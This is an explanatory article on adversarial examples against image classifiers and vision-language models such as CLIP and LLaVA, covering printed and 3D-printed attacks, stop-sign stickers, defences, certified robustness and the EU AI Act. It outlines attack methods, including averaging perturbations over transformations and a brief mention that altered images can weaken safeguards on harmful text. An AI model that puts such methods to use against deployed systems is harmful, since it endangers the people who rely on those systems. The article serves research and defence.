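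Many perturbations still worked after being printed and photographed, although nobody had designed them to. Inception v3 misclassified about two-thirds of the photographed images with single-step changes of up to 16 levels, compared with about a fifth of the photographed clean images. Subtler perturbations made in repeated steps worked less often, probably because they depended on finer patterns that printing and photography blur. The researchers also fooled a phone app with printed pictures made without access to the app's model.

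Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They photographed altered stop signs from a range of positions and found that the networks classified most of the pictures correctly. They attributed this to perturbations working only near the scale they were computed for. If a car misreads a sign only from one short stretch of road, the error may do little harm. They suggested that adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone found a way around this limitation.

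Athalye answered within days on OpenAI's website with a printed picture of a kitten that a classifier labelled a monitor or desktop computer at many sizes and angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) explained the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of raising the confidence in a wrong class for one image, they raised its average over many simulated views:

the average of log P(chosen class | t(x + r)) over random transformations t

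Each transformation t might rotate, enlarge, darken or blur the picture. They also used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a network labelled "rifle" in 82% of photographs and "turtle" in 2%.

A perturbation that works from many views has to be larger, which makes it easier to see. Suppose the boundary is at distance d in each of K views, and the directions to it are perpendicular. A single perturbation that crosses all K boundaries must have a length of at least d√K, which is ten times the original distance for 100 views. Real views overlap, so the actual increase is smaller, but the markings on the turtle's shell were still conspicuous. People would still call it a turtle, but they would notice that it had been altered.

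The best-known attack on road signs was even more visible. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A research classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. The result counters Lu and colleagues' claim that movement protects a classifier, although a complete driving system also has to find the sign, follow it over time and compare it with other information. But the result supports their doubts about small changes, since both the turtle and the sign needed patterns that a passer-by could see.

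### What can an attacker do with full access?

Attacks on open models need no such compromise. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP as a classifier on 11 collections of images. Its accuracy averaged 76.4% without an attack and fell to 0.0% on every collection when the attack could change each pixel value by up to two levels.

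The result is similar for questions about images. The table shows the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, with three encoders. Wang and colleagues measured the second and third rows, except for the zero at 8/255, and Malik and colleagues measured the rest. The first row covers three sets of questions and the others cover four.

| Encoder and attack | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
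|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP, weaker attack | 57.8% | 19.5% | 18.5% | 17.1% |
| Standard CLIP, stronger attack | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning, stronger attack | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% | – |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial training, stronger attack | 49.4% | – | – | 30.2% |

The two attacks on standard CLIP differ mainly in thoroughness. The weaker one pushes the model away from a single accepted answer. The stronger one tries several accepted answers, then uses more precise arithmetic to attack the images on which those attempts failed. Under the weaker attack alone, the model appears able to answer nearly a fifth of the questions. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

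Robust encoders help. At 2/255, adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 2.5% to 30.1%. At 8/255, using an encoder with large-scale adversarial training and adversarially training the rest of the model raised it from 0% to 30.2%. The model still gets about 70% of the questions wrong under attack, compared with about 50% when it is not attacked.

Fine-tuning also made the encoder worse at some ordinary tasks. With no attack, its classification accuracy fell from 63.1% to 16.3% on satellite photographs and from 78.6% to 57.3% on car models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on everyday scenes, which probably explains part of the loss. Anyone considering such an encoder should test it on their own kind of images.

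Malik and colleagues found two ways that adversarial training can fail. When they kept standard CLIP and adversarially trained only the parts of the model after it, accuracy without an attack fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the stronger attack was still zero. The later parts could not compensate because the attack had already corrupted the encoder's output. Combining a robust encoder with standard CLIP also failed. At 2/255, even under the weaker attack, the combination got 20.2% of questions right, compared with 47.1% for the robust encoder alone, because an attacker could exploit the weaker encoder.

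Altered images can also weaken the safeguards that keep a model from producing harmful text, and robust encoders reduce this risk as well.

### Does random noise protect a model?

Adding random noise to each image before the model processes it takes much less compute than training a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried this on LLaVA with standard CLIP, accuracy under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

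They explain the difference by measuring how noise shifts the encoder's features. Moderate noise shifted the features of clean images only slightly. It shifted those of attacked images much more, and towards the features of the original images, raising the cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71. For a robust encoder, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise, so there was little for noise to correct.

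Malik and colleagues also tested whether this protection lasts once attackers expect it. They repeated the attack using Athalye and colleagues' averaging method, with random noise in place of random views, so that the perturbation had to work on many noisy copies. The defence still helped substantially, but they concede that its benefits "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", who know everything about the system and design the attack around it. They recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who don't know what happens to an image before the model receives it.

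The record of earlier defences is a reason to take that concession seriously:

- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) got past all ten of the detection methods it tested.
- *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient hard to use, and the researchers defeated six completely and one partly.
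- *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated 13 more, most of which their inventors had already tested against attacks designed for them.

One of the nine defences from 2018 resized and padded each image at random, much like the transformations that people now propose for vision-language models. An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. Adding noise has withstood a version of that attack on LLaVA, which is better than many earlier defences did, but other attacks might still succeed.

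*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) describes a defense that changes the question instead of the image. It rewords the question in several ways, splits each version into simpler questions and combines the answers. The defense needs no access to the model's parameters, and Xu and colleagues report that it improves accuracy under several attacks. The full version multiplies the number of calls to the model, though versions that skip some of the steps make fewer calls.

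The evidence on transfer is also a reason for caution about defences that change the prompt. In models like LLaVA, the encoder processes the image without seeing the question, so a perturbation that ruins the features can spoil the answer however the question is worded. Malik and colleagues tested simpler changes to the prompt, such as warning the model that someone may have altered the image, and found only marginal gains under their stronger attack. Splitting a question into parts may work better, but an attacker who knows about this defence can compute the perturbation against several wordings at once.

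### How good are the best classifiers?

Researchers compare defended classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a fixed set of strong attacks called AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, Madry and colleagues' 2017 classifier kept an accuracy of about 45%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in 2024, and *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75.3%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, *MeanSparse* reports 62.1%, compared with 59.6% for the Swin transformer Liu and colleagues trained in 2023. The *MeanSparse* scores are among the highest published for these tests.

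A perfect score on CIFAR-10 may not be possible, because some changes of 8 levels make these tiny pictures look like another class even to people. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about 90%. By that estimate, the best classifier is about 15 percentage points behind people, which is less than its distance from a perfect score.

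### What does a certified guarantee cover?

A score on RobustBench only shows that known attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the classifier's answer for a particular image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses random noise to obtain one. The program classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer.

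The earlier formula for noise crossing a flat boundary, turned around, gives the boundary's distance d from the share p of copies that agree:

d = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Cohen and colleagues prove that a flat boundary is the worst case, so no perturbation with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the most common answer. If σ is 0.5 and 84% of the copies agree, the guaranteed distance is about 0.5. The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%.

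Cohen and colleagues used this method to certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a distance of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the figure to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

A distance of 0.5 is a weak guarantee for a large image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a change of that size spread evenly over them alters each by only a third of a level. The guarantee would also cover a one-level change to about 11% of the values, but changing all of them by one level gives a distance of 1.52. With σ = 0.5, guaranteeing that distance would require 99.9% of the noisy copies to agree. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a distance of 12.2, and with the same σ the method could guarantee only about 1.9 even if all of 100,000 noisy copies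 agreed.

The certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the chosen limit, such as a one-pixel shift, a sticker or a different camera angle. Within that limit, it guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same, even if that answer was wrong to begin with or the change to the image makes a different answer correct.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that mention adversarial examples by name. It defines them as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", so visible changes count as well as invisible ones. Providers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article doesn't set a value of ε or a minimum accuracy under attack, and it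 doesn't require a certificate.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and identifying people at a distance by their faces.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

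Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Act also leaves out some of the usual examples. Its list of high-risk biometric uses excludes software that only confirms people are who they claim to be, as when a phone recognises its owner. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign.

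Different rules apply to general-purpose models, which include large vision-language models. Since 2 August 2025, providers of models that pose "systemic risk", as the Act defines it, have had to carry out and document adversarial testing. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Adversarial testing covers any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. The Act doesn't specify a test with altered images, so a provider might meet the requirement mainly with written prompts.
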